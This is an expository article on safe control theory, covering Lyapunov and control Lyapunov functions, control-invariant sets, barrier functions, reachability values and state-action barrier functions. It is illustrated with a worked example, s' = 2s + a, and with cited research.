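# Lyapunov functions for safe control, from states to state-action pairs

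## What does it take to stay safe at every future step?

Safe control is the part of control theory concerned with keeping a system within limits for as long as it runs, such as a car that has to stay on the road or a robot arm that works next to people. One of the main tools is the Lyapunov function, which comes from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov's work on stability in the 1890s. It assigns a number to every state of a system, rather like an energy. If the number never rises, the system never reaches a state with a higher number than the one it started in. For a system steered by a controller, a control Lyapunov function is one for which every state has at least one available action that keeps the number from rising. More recent methods assign the number to a state and an action together, and the function is often learned from data instead of derived from equations.

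A controller that acts one step at a time can use a Lyapunov function to ensure that it stays within the limits at every later step.

### States, actions and constraints

In discrete time, a system moves in steps. At each step it is in some state s, the controller applies an action a, and the dynamics f give the next state, s' = f(s, a). In the simplest, deterministic case, the same state and action always lead to the same next state. For a car, the state might be its position, heading and speed, and the action might be an acceleration and a turn of the wheel. The modeller chooses what to include in the state. The usual test, given in lecture slides on reinforcement learning by Bertsekas (2024), is that the state should summarise the past well enough to make all earlier information irrelevant to the controller. Position alone fails this test, since two cars at the same spot with different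 speeds will move to different positions under the same action.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. A constraint is a condition that the state has to meet at every step. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, a tutorial on functions that prove a system safe, call the states that meet the constraint the constraint set and all the others the failure set. Lane keeping, collision avoidance and speed limits all fit this mould. (A discrete-time constraint covers only the sampled moments. Wang and colleagues caution that in practice engineers should also consider what happens between them.)

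A function is often a convenient way to describe a set. The sublevel set of a function at a given level is the set of all points where the function is at or below that level. For example, the interval from −3 to 3 is the sublevel set of |s| at level 3.

A system whose state is a single number can show most of what can go wrong. Let the dynamics be s' = 2s + a, where the controller can choose any action with |a| ≤ 1, and let the constraint be |s| ≤ 3. With a = 0, the state doubles at every step. The controller can offset this by at most 1 per step.

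### Inside the limits and already lost

Suppose the state is 1.5, halfway to the limit. The strongest push back towards zero, a = −1, gives 2 · 1.5 − 1 = 2. Repeating that action gives 3, which still just meets the constraint, and then 5, which violates it. No other choice does better, because whenever s is above 1, even the lowest possible next state, 2s − 1, is higher than s. The state 1.5 therefore meets the constraint now but leads to a violation whatever the controller does.

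A controller that checks only the next step accepts any action for which the next state meets the constraint. At s = 1.5, every action between −1 and 0 passes. At s = 2, only a = −1 passes, and at s = 3 no action does. The check therefore reveals a problem only when no acceptable action is left, several steps after the mistake.

However many steps ahead a check looks, some state slightly above 1 will pass it and fail later. A two-step check would still pass s = 1.5, which reaches 2 and then 3 but must break the constraint on the third step. Even the best action doubles the distance between the state and 1 at each step, so a system that starts at 1.001 can meet the constraint for ten steps but must break it on the eleventh. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) explain in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* that guaranteeing safety requires predicting ahead for a number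 of steps that is not known in advance.

Passing every finite check does not always guarantee that a controller can stay safe forever. *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control* (Bertsekas, 1972) constructs a one-dimensional system with a region in which a controller can stay for any number of steps fixed beforehand, but there is no starting point from which it can stay forever. The paper also shows that passing every finite check is enough under a compactness condition. This condition holds trivially when there are only finitely many states and actions, as in a digital computer, and it also holds in the earlier example.

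Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, describe a similar case in which an autonomous car drives towards stopped traffic at high speed. Accelerating causes no immediate collision, but it may bring the car to a point where braking can no longer prevent one. They regard this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control and extend it to dialogue, using the example of a chatbot that suggests a child take a bowl for heating food. The suggestion causes no immediate harm, but the bowl may be metal, and the child's next step is to put it in the microwave.

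How much room a system needs depends on its state, as Wang and colleagues show in their tutorial with a simulated vehicle on a race track. The vehicle's state consists of two position coordinates, heading, speed and turn rate. Its speed can change by at most 1 metre per second each second, so from its top permitted speed of 1.5 metres per second it needs about 1.1 metres to slow to the lowest permitted speed. The workspace is only 6 metres long and 4 metres wide. The computed region of positions from which the vehicle can avoid leaving the track shrinks inwards from the track's edges as speed increases, so some positions that are safe at low speed become unsafe.

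### Sets that a controller can keep

The one-step check failed in the example because it tested the next state against the wrong set. Suppose the controller requires |s'| ≤ 1 instead of |s'| ≤ 3. From any state between −1 and 1, the action a = −s is available and gives s' = 2s − s = s, so the state stays where it is. Any action that passes the check keeps the next state between −1 and 1, where an acceptable action again exists, so checking one step at a time is enough to stay safe at every future step.

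Control theorists distinguish two properties here, and the difference matters a good deal for everything built on them.

A set is control-invariant if, from each state in it, some sequence of actions keeps the system inside forever. For discrete-time systems, Wang and colleagues define it as a set where, from every state, some action leads in one step to a state in the set. The two definitions are equivalent because this step can be repeated.

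A set is forward-invariant under a given policy if the system never leaves the set while it follows that policy.

The interval |s| ≤ 1 is control-invariant, which means that at every state in it, some action keeps the system inside. A policy still has to choose such actions. The interval is forward-invariant under the policy a = −s, but not under a = 0, since a system that starts at 0.5 moves to 1, then 2, then 4. The interval |s| ≤ 3 is not control-invariant, and it is not forward-invariant under any policy, because the system eventually leaves it from states like 1.5 whatever actions are chosen.

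Bertsekas called a region infinitely reachable if a controller can stay in it forever from at least one starting state, and strongly reachable if it can do so from every starting state in the region. He proved that a region is infinitely reachable exactly when it contains a strongly reachable region. In the example, |s| ≤ 3 is infinitely reachable but not strongly reachable, and the largest strongly reachable region inside it is |s| ≤ 1. Unlike the example, his setting included disturbances that the controller could not predict and had to withstand in every possible combination. He also proved that if a controller can succeed with a rule that changes over time, it can succeed with a fixed one, which is part of why it is reasonable to look for policies that depend only on the current state.

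### Putting the future into one number

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a controller learns from the costs or rewards that follow its actions. The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the total cost the system will accumulate from there if it follows the policy. The state-action value function, usually written Q(s, a), gives the total for taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. (Low values are good here because they measure cost, whereas most textbooks use rewards and look for high values.) Because the total covers an endless future, it usually involves a discount factor γ, a number up to 1, and a cost t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. With γ below 1, the total stays finite as long as the individual costs are bounded.

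For the best possible policy, with c(s) as the cost of being in state s, the two functions satisfy

Q(s, a) = c(s) + γ · V(s'), where V(s) = min over a of Q(s, a).

The first equation splits the total into the current cost and all later costs. Learning methods start with a guess for Q and use this split to repeatedly correct Q's value at one state-action pair using its values at the next state.

Safety fits into this scheme with a suitable cost. In the running example, let c(s) be 1 when |s| > 3 and 0 otherwise, and let γ be 0.9. From s = 1.5, the best action, −1, delays the first violation to the third step, after which the state never recovers. The discounted total is 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + …, or 7.29. With a = 0 the violation comes one step earlier and the total is 8.1, and with a = 1 the total is 9. From s = 0.5, the actions −1 and 0 both give a total of 0, while a = 1 gives 7.29, because it leads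 to 2 and from there to 3 and 5. That last pair would pass a one-step check against |s| ≤ 3, but its nonzero Q value shows that a violation follows later.

A small discount factor can make distant violations hard to detect, though. At s = 1.001, where the first unavoidable violation is eleven steps away, the lowest cost is about 3.1 with γ = 0.9 but only about 0.001 with γ = 0.5. A safe state has a lowest cost of zero, so in exact arithmetic either value is enough to show that a violation is unavoidable. A learned approximation could easily miss a difference of 0.001.

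Bertsekas had already pointed out that staying in a region can be written as a cost-minimisation problem, where a trajectory has zero cost if it always meets the constraints and infinite cost if it ever breaks them. The link to Q functions in reinforcement learning came much later. *State-action control barrier functions* (2023) proposes a function of state and action whose sign marks the safe actions, and cites Q functions as its inspiration.

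### When the controller is learned

Every calculation so far used the formula s' = 2s + a. For many systems, nobody has a formula that is good enough. According to Massiani and colleagues, the standard tools for computing safe sets depend on accurate models and often need too much computation to be practical, even when there is no time pressure. The designer instead has a record of transitions, each consisting of a state, the action the controller applied, and the state that followed.

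A record of this kind covers some state-action pairs densely and others hardly at all, and the training distribution, P(s, a), describes how densely it covers each pair. In *Lyapunov Density Models*, Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022) call a pair in-distribution if its density reaches a chosen threshold. The distinction matters because a learned model tends to be reliable only near its training data. Elsewhere its predictions can be wrong by any amount, and a controller that searches for the action with the best predicted outcome is likely to choose one that looks good only because the prediction is wrong. Kang and colleagues call this model exploitation.

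Suppose someone records the running example only under gentle actions, with |a| ≤ 0.2, and fits a flexible model to the data. The model may be very accurate in that range. For a = −1 at s = 1.5, it may predict a next state of 1, and nothing in the data contradicts this. The controller then treats 1.5 as a state it can recover from, but the true next state is 2.

Allowing only pairs that are common in the data is another one-step check, with data density in place of |s| ≤ 3. It can fail in the same way, because a familiar action can lead to a state where every available action is unfamiliar. Familiarity is a simple condition that tends to help accuracy but, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge, does not ensure it.

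Another approach is to learn directly which pairs are safe, without a model. Massiani and colleagues tried this on a simulated toy system with a one-dimensional state, where the learner had to find out which actions to forbid a given policy from taking. After 20 episodes and 196 samples, the resulting controller kept the system safe from nearly every starting state where that was possible. The system entered the failure set four times during learning, which is harmless in simulation but would be a serious objection with a real car. The learned set of permitted pairs was also 43% too small, but the resulting actions differed from the best safe ones by only 2% of the action range on average, because the set was accurate where it mattered for the given policy. A one-dimensional example cannot show how far these results carry over to systems with many dimensions.

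We therefore need to know which sets a controller can keep the state in forever, what kind of function has sublevel sets with that property, and how to judge a state-action pair without a model to compute the next state. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) explains that a function defined on such pairs lets a controller evaluate a candidate action without propagating it through the dynamics. The function must already account for the action's consequences, so the accuracy of the evaluation depends entirely on how the function was learned.

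A greedy controller picks whichever action has the lowest value in the current state, without planning further ahead. This is safe with the exact Q of the running example. From s = 0.5, every action between −1 and 0 has the lowest value, zero, and leads to a state in the interval |s| ≤ 1. With a learned function, the greedy choice may be unsafe because an action may have the lowest value only through an error in the function.

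## How do Lyapunov functions and control-invariant sets keep a system within bounds?

Once a policy is fixed, each state of the system determines the next. A Lyapunov function for this system is a function W of the state that is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and never higher at the next state than at the current one. Because W never increases from one state to the next, its sublevel sets are forward-invariant, as Blanchini and Miani note in *Set-Theoretic Methods in Control* (2008).

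In the running example, s' = 2s + a with |a| ≤ 1, the policy a = −1.5s stays within the action limit when |s| ≤ 2/3. It gives s' = 0.5s, so |s| halves at every step. On that interval, |s| is a Lyapunov function for the system under this policy, with 0 as the target.

### When the controller can choose

A control Lyapunov function is the counterpart for a system whose policy is still open. The version that Kang and colleagues use is a continuous function W that grows without limit as the state moves away from the target in any direction. It also has to meet three conditions:

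- for every state s, some action a gives W(f(s, a)) ≤ W(s);
- W is positive at every state other than the target;
- W is zero at the target.

The target has to be an equilibrium, meaning a state that some action leaves unchanged.

Every sublevel set of such a function is control-invariant. For any level ℓ, if a state s has W(s) ≤ ℓ, then by the first condition some action leads to a next state s' with W(s') ≤ W(s) ≤ ℓ, so s' is in the set too. The same argument applies at s' and at every state after it, so an endless sequence of actions can keep the system in the set.

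The proof uses only the first condition, and only at states inside the set. If the condition fails at some states far from the target, the sublevel sets that exclude those states are still control-invariant. The other two conditions, together with continuity, make the sets useful for stabilisation. They ensure that the sets shrink to the target as the level decreases to zero, so a controller can keep the system within any given distance of the target if it starts close enough. Without these conditions, W could be zero everywhere. It would then never increase, but its only non-empty sublevel set would be the whole state space, which doesn't help meet a constraint.

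The first condition is called non-strict because it allows W to stay the same. It is enough to keep the system in a set, but not to make it approach the target. Under a = −s, the running example never moves, so |s| never rises but also never reaches zero.

The strict version requires that some action lower W at every state other than the target. This is meant to give convergence, but the controller still has to lower W by enough. For example, the policy a = 0.25 − 1.5s gives s' = 0.25 + 0.5s. Starting from s = 0.8, the state moves to 0.65, 0.575, and then 0.5375, falling at every step but never getting below 0.5. A common remedy is to require W to shrink by at least a fixed fraction at each step, so it must approach zero.

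### How far the condition holds in the example

For |s| to be a control Lyapunov function, some action with |a| ≤ 1 must give |2s + a| ≤ |s|. The best action reduces |2s + a| to 2|s| − 1, or to zero if |s| is at most 0.5. The condition becomes 2|s| − 1 ≤ |s|, which holds exactly when |s| ≤ 1.

When |s| is between 0 and 1, the controller can reduce it, but by less as |s| nears 1. The best action reduces |s| by a quarter at 0.8, to 0.6, and by about 1% at 0.99. At 1, the controller can at best keep |s| at 1.

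The running example has no control Lyapunov function on the whole line, only one that works on |s| ≤ 1, because the action is limited. If the controller could choose any real number, a = −2s would take every state to zero in one step, and |s| would be a control Lyapunov function everywhere. With |a| ≤ 1, the state grows without bound from any starting point where |s| > 1, whatever the controller does, so any function that grows without limit in every direction must eventually rise above its starting value.

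A safe sublevel set must satisfy the constraint and lie within the region where the Lyapunov condition holds, so the level here can be at most 1, not 3.

### From a function to a policy

In discrete time, when f is known, a controller can search for an action that does not raise W. Much of the classical theory is in continuous time, where the dynamics give the state's velocity ṡ. The question there is whether a single formula can give a suitable action at every state.

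Zvi Artstein answered the question of existence in 1983. His theorem applies to control-affine systems, in which the velocity is a drift that does not depend on the action plus a term proportional to the action:

ṡ = p(s) + g(s) · a.

If such a system has a smooth strict control Lyapunov function, it also has a stabilising policy that is smooth everywhere except possibly at the target. Artstein's proof showed that this policy exists but not how to write it down in practice. Sontag (1989), in *A 'universal' construction of Artstein's theorem on nonlinear stabilization*, gave an explicit formula, assuming that p and g are smooth, that the drift is zero at the target, and that the action can be any real number, or any real vector if there are several inputs.

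For a single input, the formula uses two numbers at each state. The first, d, is the gradient of W times p(s) and gives the rate at which W changes with no action. The second, b, is the gradient of W times g(s) and gives the extra rate per unit of action. The total rate of change of W is d + b · a. If b is not zero, a large enough action of the right sign makes this total negative. If b is zero, the action has no immediate effect on W, so d must be negative. For a control-affine system, the strict Lyapunov condition therefore reduces to d < 0 wherever b = 0 away from the target.

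Sontag's policy is

a = −(d + √(d² + b⁴)) / b when b ≠ 0, and a = 0 when b = 0.

Substituting Sontag's formula into d + b · a gives a rate of −√(d² + b⁴), which is negative at every state other than the target. Dividing by b causes no problem away from the target. When b is close to zero there, d is negative, so the two terms in the numerator nearly cancel and the action goes to zero along with b. Sontag found the formula by treating d and b at each state as the coefficients of a one-dimensional linear system and solving a standard optimal control problem for it.

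The policy is continuous at the target if W has what Sontag calls the small control property, meaning that arbitrarily small actions are enough to make W fall near the target. Sontag argues that the approach is practical because a control Lyapunov function is usually easier to find than a policy. Someone who proposes a policy often has to produce a Lyapunov function anyway to prove that it works.

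The assumption of unlimited actions matters a good deal for safety. Consider ṡ = s + a, a continuous-time relative of the running example, with W = s²/2. Here d = s² and b = s, so the formula gives a = −(1 + √2)s, or about −2.41s, and the state decays to zero from any starting point. If the controller is limited to |a| ≤ 1, the formula's action exceeds the limit once |s| is above about 0.41. The action −1 still decreases W for any s between 0 and 1, so the system can be stabilised from some states where the formula's action is not allowed. Artstein's original theorem also covers closed sets of allowed actions, but it doesn't give a formula. *Universal formulas for feedback stabilization with respect to Minkowski balls* (2000) gives explicit formulas for actions restricted to certain balls.

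The control-affine assumption is needed as well. *Nonsmooth Control-Lyapunov Functions* (2001) repeats Sontag's example of a system with three state variables and three inputs, whose velocities are a₂a₃, a₁a₃ and a₁a₂. The squared distance to the origin is a smooth strict control Lyapunov function, since away from the origin the controller can move one nonzero variable toward zero while holding the other two fixed. Yet no continuous policy stabilises the system. Roger Brockett had proved that a continuous stabilising policy can exist only if the velocities available near the target include every sufficiently small vector. Here the velocity (0, ε, ε) is unavailable for any nonzero ε, because the second and third entries require all three inputs to be nonzero, which makes the first entry nonzero too.

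### Where no smooth function exists

A system can also be possible to stabilise and still have no smooth control Lyapunov function. Rifford, in *The Stabilization Problem*, gives an example in the plane, with state (x, y) and one action between −1 and 1:

ẋ = a(x² − y²), ẏ = 2axy.

From any point off the x-axis, the system can only move along the circle that passes through that point and the origin and has its centre on the y-axis. From a point on the x-axis, it can only move along the axis. The action sets the speed and direction of travel. All these paths lead to the origin, so the controller can approach the target from anywhere.

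Suppose a smooth control Lyapunov function existed. On each circle it would be zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, so it would reach a maximum somewhere on the circle. At that point its rate of change along the circle is zero, and the system can only move along the circle. No action can therefore make the function decrease there, which contradicts the strict condition. For example, the squared distance x² + y² changes at the rate 2ax(x² + y²), which is zero everywhere on the y-axis whatever the action.

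The top of the circle is also where a policy has to choose between going left and going right. Sontag's *Stability and Stabilization* describes the same difficulty with a shopping cart that can roll and turn but cannot slide sideways. To reach a spot directly beside it, the cart has to turn first, and at some orientation the policy must switch abruptly from turning one way to turning the other. Obstacles create the same difficulty. A dog that wants to reach a cat behind a wall, for example, has to decide which end of the wall to run around. The difficulty is especially relevant to collision avoidance, where the constraint often leaves a hole in the middle of the state space.

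For systems like these, Rifford proved that a control Lyapunov function still exists if it is allowed to have certain kinks. It must be semiconcave away from the target, meaning that locally it is the sum of a concave function and a smooth one. An example is the minimum of several smooth functions. If each function measures the length of one route, the minimum has a kink where the two shortest routes are equally long. Where the Lyapunov function is differentiable, some action must make it fall at a rate at least equal to its current value, so progress cannot stall as it did in the discrete example. The resulting policy is generally discontinuous.

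Discrete-time control avoids part of this problem because the Lyapunov condition compares W at two states and involves no derivative. If the controller in the circle example holds each action for a short fixed time, a step in either direction from the top of a circle ends strictly closer to the origin. The squared distance therefore meets the strict condition in the sampled system but not in the original one. The policy still has to jump at the top, but the proof of control invariance does not require a continuous policy.

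### The largest set that a controller can keep

For a designer who only wants to meet a constraint, the best control-invariant set is usually the largest, because it leaves the controller the most freedom. *Convex computation of the maximum controlled invariant set for polynomial control systems* (Korda, Henrion and Jones, 2016) defines this set as all initial states from which some sequence of allowed actions meets the constraint forever. Other authors call it the viability kernel. There is only one such set, because any union of control-invariant sets is also control-invariant. Each state in the union can use the actions that worked in the set it came from.

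The standard way to compute the largest control-invariant set within a constraint is to work backwards from the constraint. For any set Z, let R(Z) be the states in Z from which some action leads to a state in Z. In *Infinite Time Reachability*, Bertsekas proved that Z is control-invariant exactly when R(Z) = Z. The iteration starts with X₀, the set of states that meet the constraint, and repeatedly computes Xₖ₊₁ = R(Xₖ), which removes the states from which every action leads out of Xₖ. Xₖ is therefore the set of states from which the controller can meet the constraint now and for k more steps.

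In the running example every set in the sequence is an interval. If the current set is |s| ≤ c, a state survives when some action gives |2s + a| ≤ c. The action can offset up to 1, so the requirement is 2|s| ≤ c + 1, and the new bound is (c + 1)/2. Starting from 3, the bounds are

3, 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125, …

Each round halves the gap between the bound and 1, so after k rounds the bound is 1 + 2 · 2⁻ᵏ. This converges to 1, the bound of the largest control-invariant set found earlier by inspection.

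None of the intermediate intervals is control-invariant, because if the system starts at an edge beyond 1, every action takes it further out. A numerical program has to stop at one of these intervals, so the set it returns is unsafe. For example, a program that stops once the bound changes by less than 0.01 returns an interval with a bound of about 1.008. This is close to the exact bound of 1, but a system that starts at that edge will break the constraint after nine steps, even with the best possible actions.

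The same recursion can safely be stopped early if it starts from a small control-invariant set and grows. The single state 0 is control-invariant because a = 0 keeps the system there. The states that can reach it in one step are those with |s| ≤ 0.5. Repeating the calculation gives bounds of 0.75, 0.875 and so on, which also approach 1. Each of these intervals is control-invariant, so stopping early only leaves out some states from which the system could also be kept within bounds.

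An interval that is too large can still prove that some states are unsafe. For example, no controller can keep the system within bounds from 1.5, because 1.5 lies outside |s| ≤ 1.25. Proving that a state is safe requires a control-invariant interval that contains it. Korda and colleagues describe the shrinking iteration, alongside an expansive counterpart, as the central tool in more than four decades of work on the problem. They also cite a method for linear systems that combines the two and stops after finitely many rounds with a control-invariant set as close to the largest one as the user wants.

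With finitely many states and actions, the shrinking iteration always reaches its limit in finitely many rounds, because each round either removes a state or leaves the set unchanged. Otherwise, whether it does so can be hard to determine, even for linear systems. Bertsekas proved that the sets converge to the largest control-invariant set under the compactness condition mentioned earlier.

Bertsekas allows for disturbances, in which case a state remains after a round only if one action works for every disturbance that might follow. Suppose each step of the running example adds an unpredictable push of up to 0.2 in either direction. The controller must now choose a so that |2s + a| ≤ c − 0.2, and the new bound becomes (c + 0.8)/2. The limit drops from 1 to 0.8, so the safe interval shrinks by a fifth, even though the disturbance is small compared with the constraint at 3.

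### From sets back to functions

We can also build a Lyapunov function from an invariant set. Blanchini and Miani organise their book around this approach, using sets that suit the control problem.

For a linear system, we can build a Lyapunov function by scaling a single control-invariant set. Suppose the set is convex and has the target at its centre. If an action a keeps the state s inside the set, then half the action keeps half the state inside a half-size copy of the set, because the dynamics are linear. The same holds for any smaller copy, and the smaller action still satisfies a limit such as |a| ≤ 1. Now let W(s) be the size of the smallest copy that contains s. Every sublevel set of W up to size 1 is control-invariant, so W meets the non-strict Lyapunov condition there. For the interval |s| ≤ 1, W(s) is |s|. Beyond 1, |s| no longer meets the condition, because a larger copy of the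 interval would require larger actions than the controller can take.

Bertsekas used a related idea to get sets that are much easier to compute. For linear systems with disturbances, he looked for control-invariant ellipsoids, each defined by a single matrix K as the set of states s with sᵀKs ≤ 1. A matrix recursion finds K and a linear policy that keeps the system inside the ellipsoid. It succeeds if the system can be stabilised and the limits on the actions are wide enough. His proof also shows that without disturbances, sᵀKs falls at every step under that policy, so it is a strict Lyapunov function. However, the largest control-invariant set is rarely an ellipsoid, so the method may leave out a good part of it.

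### Barrier functions

A Lyapunov function is tied to a target, but many safety problems have no target. For example, a car that has to stay on the road may be allowed to drive anywhere on it. Such problems can use a control barrier function, which is a function B of the state whose zero sublevel set, the states with B(s) ≤ 0, is control-invariant and contains only states that satisfy the constraint. Unlike a Lyapunov function, B does not need its minimum at a particular state, and its other sublevel sets need not be control-invariant.

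Only the level of B at the boundary matters, so B may rise while the system is well inside the set. *Learning Performance-oriented Control Barrier Functions Under Complex Safety Constraints and Limited Actuation* (Manda, Chen and Fazlyab, 2024) uses the standard continuous-time condition. In its simplest form, with signs converted so that low values are safe, some action must keep the rate of change of B at or below −αB, where α is a positive constant. Inside the set, B is negative, so −αB is positive and B may rise, but the maximum rate shrinks as B approaches zero and is zero at the boundary.

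A car approaching a wall gives a simple example. Let x be the distance to the wall in metres and v the speed towards it in metres per second, and suppose the brakes can reduce the speed by 1 metre per second each second. The constraint is x ≥ 0. The function −x is not a control barrier function, because at x = 0 a moving car hits the wall no matter how hard it brakes. A better choice is

B(x, v) = v²/2 − x,

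the stopping distance minus the distance left. At 1.5 metres per second the car needs 1.125 metres to stop, so with 2 metres left B is −0.875. Under full braking, the stopping distance and the distance left shrink at the same rate, and B stays constant. The boundary condition therefore holds everywhere, and the car is free to accelerate or coast as long as B is below zero.

In discrete time, the corresponding condition is that some action gives B(s') ≤ (1 − α)B(s), with α between 0 and 1. In the running example, |s| − 1 is a control barrier function. With α = 0.5 and s = 0.8, B(s) is −0.2, so the next state must have B(s') ≤ −0.1, which means |s'| ≤ 0.9. Actions from −1 to −0.7 satisfy this condition. At s = 1, only a = −1 satisfies it.

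Control barrier functions are mainly used in safety filters. A safety filter takes the action proposed by another controller and replaces it with the nearest action that passes the test. At s = 0.8, for example, the filter changes a proposed action of 0 to −0.7 but leaves −0.9 unchanged. For control-affine systems the test is a linear inequality in the action, so if the limits on the action are also linear, the filter only has to solve a small convex optimisation problem at each moment.

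How well the filter works depends on B. Manda and colleagues caution that if a designer writes down B from the constraints alone, ignoring the limits on the actions, the system may reach a state where no action passes the filter. B can also be too restrictive. The interval |s| ≤ 0.1 is control-invariant, and a filter based on it would be safe, but it would block most of the actions the other controller might propose. Manda and colleagues therefore look for the control barrier function with the largest zero sublevel set.

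### The worst value still to come

One particular function has the largest control-invariant set as its zero sublevel set. Let h be a function that describes the constraint, positive at states that violate it and zero or negative at states that meet it. In the running example, h(s) = |s| − 3. The reachability value B* is the smallest achievable worst future value of h:

B*(s) = min over action sequences of (max over t ≥ 0 of h(sₜ)), starting from s₀ = s.

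Some sequence of actions keeps h at or below 0 forever exactly when B*(s) is at most 0, so the states with B*(s) ≤ 0 form the largest control-invariant set. This assumes that a best sequence exists, which again relies on compactness. For the car and the wall, with h = −x, the controller's best option is to brake fully. The furthest point the car then reaches, relative to the wall, is v²/2 − x, so the barrier function above is exactly B*.

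The worst value from now on is either the current value or the worst value from the next state on. This gives a recursion:

B*(s) = max{h(s), min over a of B*(f(s, a))}.

Therefore, the minimum of B*(f(s, a)) over actions a never exceeds B*(s), which is the non-strict Lyapunov condition. Every sublevel set of B* is thus control-invariant and can serve as a safe set with its own margin. For the car, the set B* ≤ −0.5 contains the states from which it can always stop at least half a metre short of the wall.

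To compute B*, a program can start with B₀ = h and apply the right-hand side of the recursion again and again. The zero sublevel set of Bₖ is the set Xₖ from the backward iteration, so this is the same calculation with numbers in place of sets. In the running example it can be done by hand. For |s| ≤ 1, the value is |s| − 3 from the start and never changes. For |s| > 1, it is

Bₖ(s) = 2ᵏ(|s| − 1) − 2,

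which reaches zero at |s| = 1 + 2 · 2⁻ᵏ, as before. The slope outside the interval doubles with every round. In the limit, B* is −2 at |s| = 1 and infinite just beyond it, since the state then grows without bound.

A smooth approximation of B* can go wrong at the jump. B* stays at or below −2 all the way to the edge at 1, so its value doesn't show that the state is close to danger. An approximation that rises gradually from −2 would cross zero somewhere beyond 1 and count as safe some states from which the controller can no longer keep the system within bounds. Capping h at some positive number makes the values finite but does not remove the jump.

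In continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation of the Hamilton–Jacobi type. The version that Manda and colleagues use also multiplies the value of h at each future time by a factor that grows exponentially. Since the factor is always positive, it does not change which values are above zero, so it still describes the largest control-invariant set. It does change the recursion. In discrete time, with a factor of ρ per step, the recursion becomes

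B(s) = max{h(s), ρ · min over a of B(f(s, a))},

so some action gives B(s') ≤ B(s)/ρ. This is the barrier condition from the previous part with 1 − α = 1/ρ.

### The cost of a grid

The usual numerical method stores the value at the points of a grid covering the state space, and updates every point in every round. The number of points is the number per axis raised to the power of the number of state variables. With 100 points per axis and 8 bytes per value, memory alone grows as follows:

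| State variables | Grid points | Memory for one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 800 bytes |
| 2 | 10 thousand | 80 kilobytes |
| 3 | 1 million | 8 megabytes |
| 5 | 10 billion | 80 gigabytes |
| 7 | 100 trillion | 800 terabytes |

The car-and-wall example has two state variables. The race-track vehicle in the tutorial by Wang and colleagues has five, and the F-16 aircraft model that Manda and colleagues use as a test has seven. Each update also involves a search over actions, which gets harder as the number of inputs grows. A coarser grid has fewer points but blurs the boundary of the safe set, and even 20 points per axis gives more than a billion points in seven dimensions. Blanchini and Miani recall that engineers abandoned set-based methods for a time because computers could not handle them. Faster machines have brought the methods back into use, but each additional state variable still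 multiplies the computation by the number of points per axis.

Korda and colleagues avoid the grid for systems with polynomial dynamics. They express the volume of the largest control-invariant set as the solution of an infinite-dimensional linear programme and approximate it with a sequence of finite convex problems. Each problem yields a polynomial that describes a set containing the true one, and these sets converge to the true set as the polynomial's degree rises. Because they approximate it from outside, they are generally not control-invariant, like the sets that the backward iteration produces when it stops early. Korda and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and recommend the sets for finding the limits of what a controller can achieve.

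Searching directly for a control Lyapunov function with a suitable sublevel set gives a set that is safe to use. For nonlinear systems, however, this typically leads to non-convex optimisation problems that are hard to solve, according to Korda and colleagues. Manda and colleagues instead train a neural network to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at sampled states. This removes the need for a grid, but the result must be checked before use. Their method also still needs the formula for the dynamics, both to train the function and to run the filter.

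## What changes when safety is judged for state-action pairs?

A barrier function B assigns values only to states, so a controller that uses B to test actions needs the dynamics each time it acts, even if B is already known. A function G(s, a) of the state and the action lets the controller compare the available actions directly.

### Why include the action

*Safety with Agency* (2025), which describes a filter that assists human drivers in a racing simulator, points out that designers may use a model to construct the barrier function and that the filter may also use one while it runs. Learning the barrier function B from recorded transitions removes only the need for a model during construction. If the filter still relies on a fitted model at run time, errors in the learned B and in that model compound, according to *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control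 under Constraints*.

There is also a benefit when the dynamics are known. *State-action control barrier functions* mostly assumes a known f, and its main aim is a faster filter. For a nonlinear system, B(f(s, a)) ≤ 0 is usually a non-convex condition on the action, which is hard to solve many times a second. A designer who learns G directly can choose a form that is convex in the action. For a single input, the form is

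G(s, a) = q₁(s) + q₂(s) · a + q₃(s) · a², with q₃(s) ≥ 0.

In the running example, the barrier function s² − 1 gives (2s + a)² − 1, which expands to (4s² − 1) + 4s · a + a² and so has this form. The three coefficients can come from a large neural network, because the controller evaluates them only once per step and then solves a simple problem in a. A valid function of this form exists for any control-affine system whose linearisation at the target can be stabilised, but other systems may not have one.

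The second reason to include the action is that some constraints apply to state-action pairs. Suppose again that someone recorded the running example in all states up to 3, but only under gentle actions, with |a| ≤ 0.2. The state 0.5 is then familiar, and the controller could hold the state there with a = −0.5, but that action is not in the recordings. If the controller uses only familiar actions, the state moves from 0.5 to at least 0.8, then to at least 1.4, and eventually leaves the recorded range. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (2023) uses a barrier function of the state to avoid unfamiliar states. A limit on states alone does not stop a controller from taking an unfamiliar action in a familiar state, which matters when a learned model takes both as inputs.

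### Invariant sets of pairs

Kang and colleagues call a set of pairs state-action control-invariant if, from every pair (s, a) in the set, some sequence of later actions keeps all later pairs in the set. As with states, it is enough to check that this holds for one step, so every (s, a) in the set must have a next action a' such that (f(s, a), a') is also in the set.

A state-action pair already fixes the first action, so the controller can choose only the later ones. In the running example, the state 0.5 is safe, but the pair (0.5, 1) is not, because it leads to the state 2.

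Any control-invariant set of states C can be lifted to the set of all pairs (s, a) for which both s and f(s, a) are in C. The lifted set is state-action control-invariant because, for any pair (s, a) in it, the next state s' = f(s, a) is in C. Since C is control-invariant, some action a' leads from s' to a state in C, so the pair (s', a') is also in the lifted set.

A set of pairs also defines a set of states, called its projection, which contains every state that appears in at least one pair. If the set of pairs is state-action control-invariant, its projection is control-invariant, because each state in the projection is paired with an action that keeps the next state in the projection.

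For the interval |s| ≤ 1, the lifted set consists of the pairs with

|s| ≤ 1 and |2s + a| ≤ 1,

where |a| ≤ 1 as before. At s = 0 it contains every available action, at 0.5 the actions from −1 to 0, at 0.8 those from −1 to −0.6, and at 1 only −1. The function G(s, a) = max(|s|, |2s + a|) describes the lifted set as its sublevel set at level 1. Its lower levels give the lifted sets of the smaller intervals |s| ≤ ℓ.

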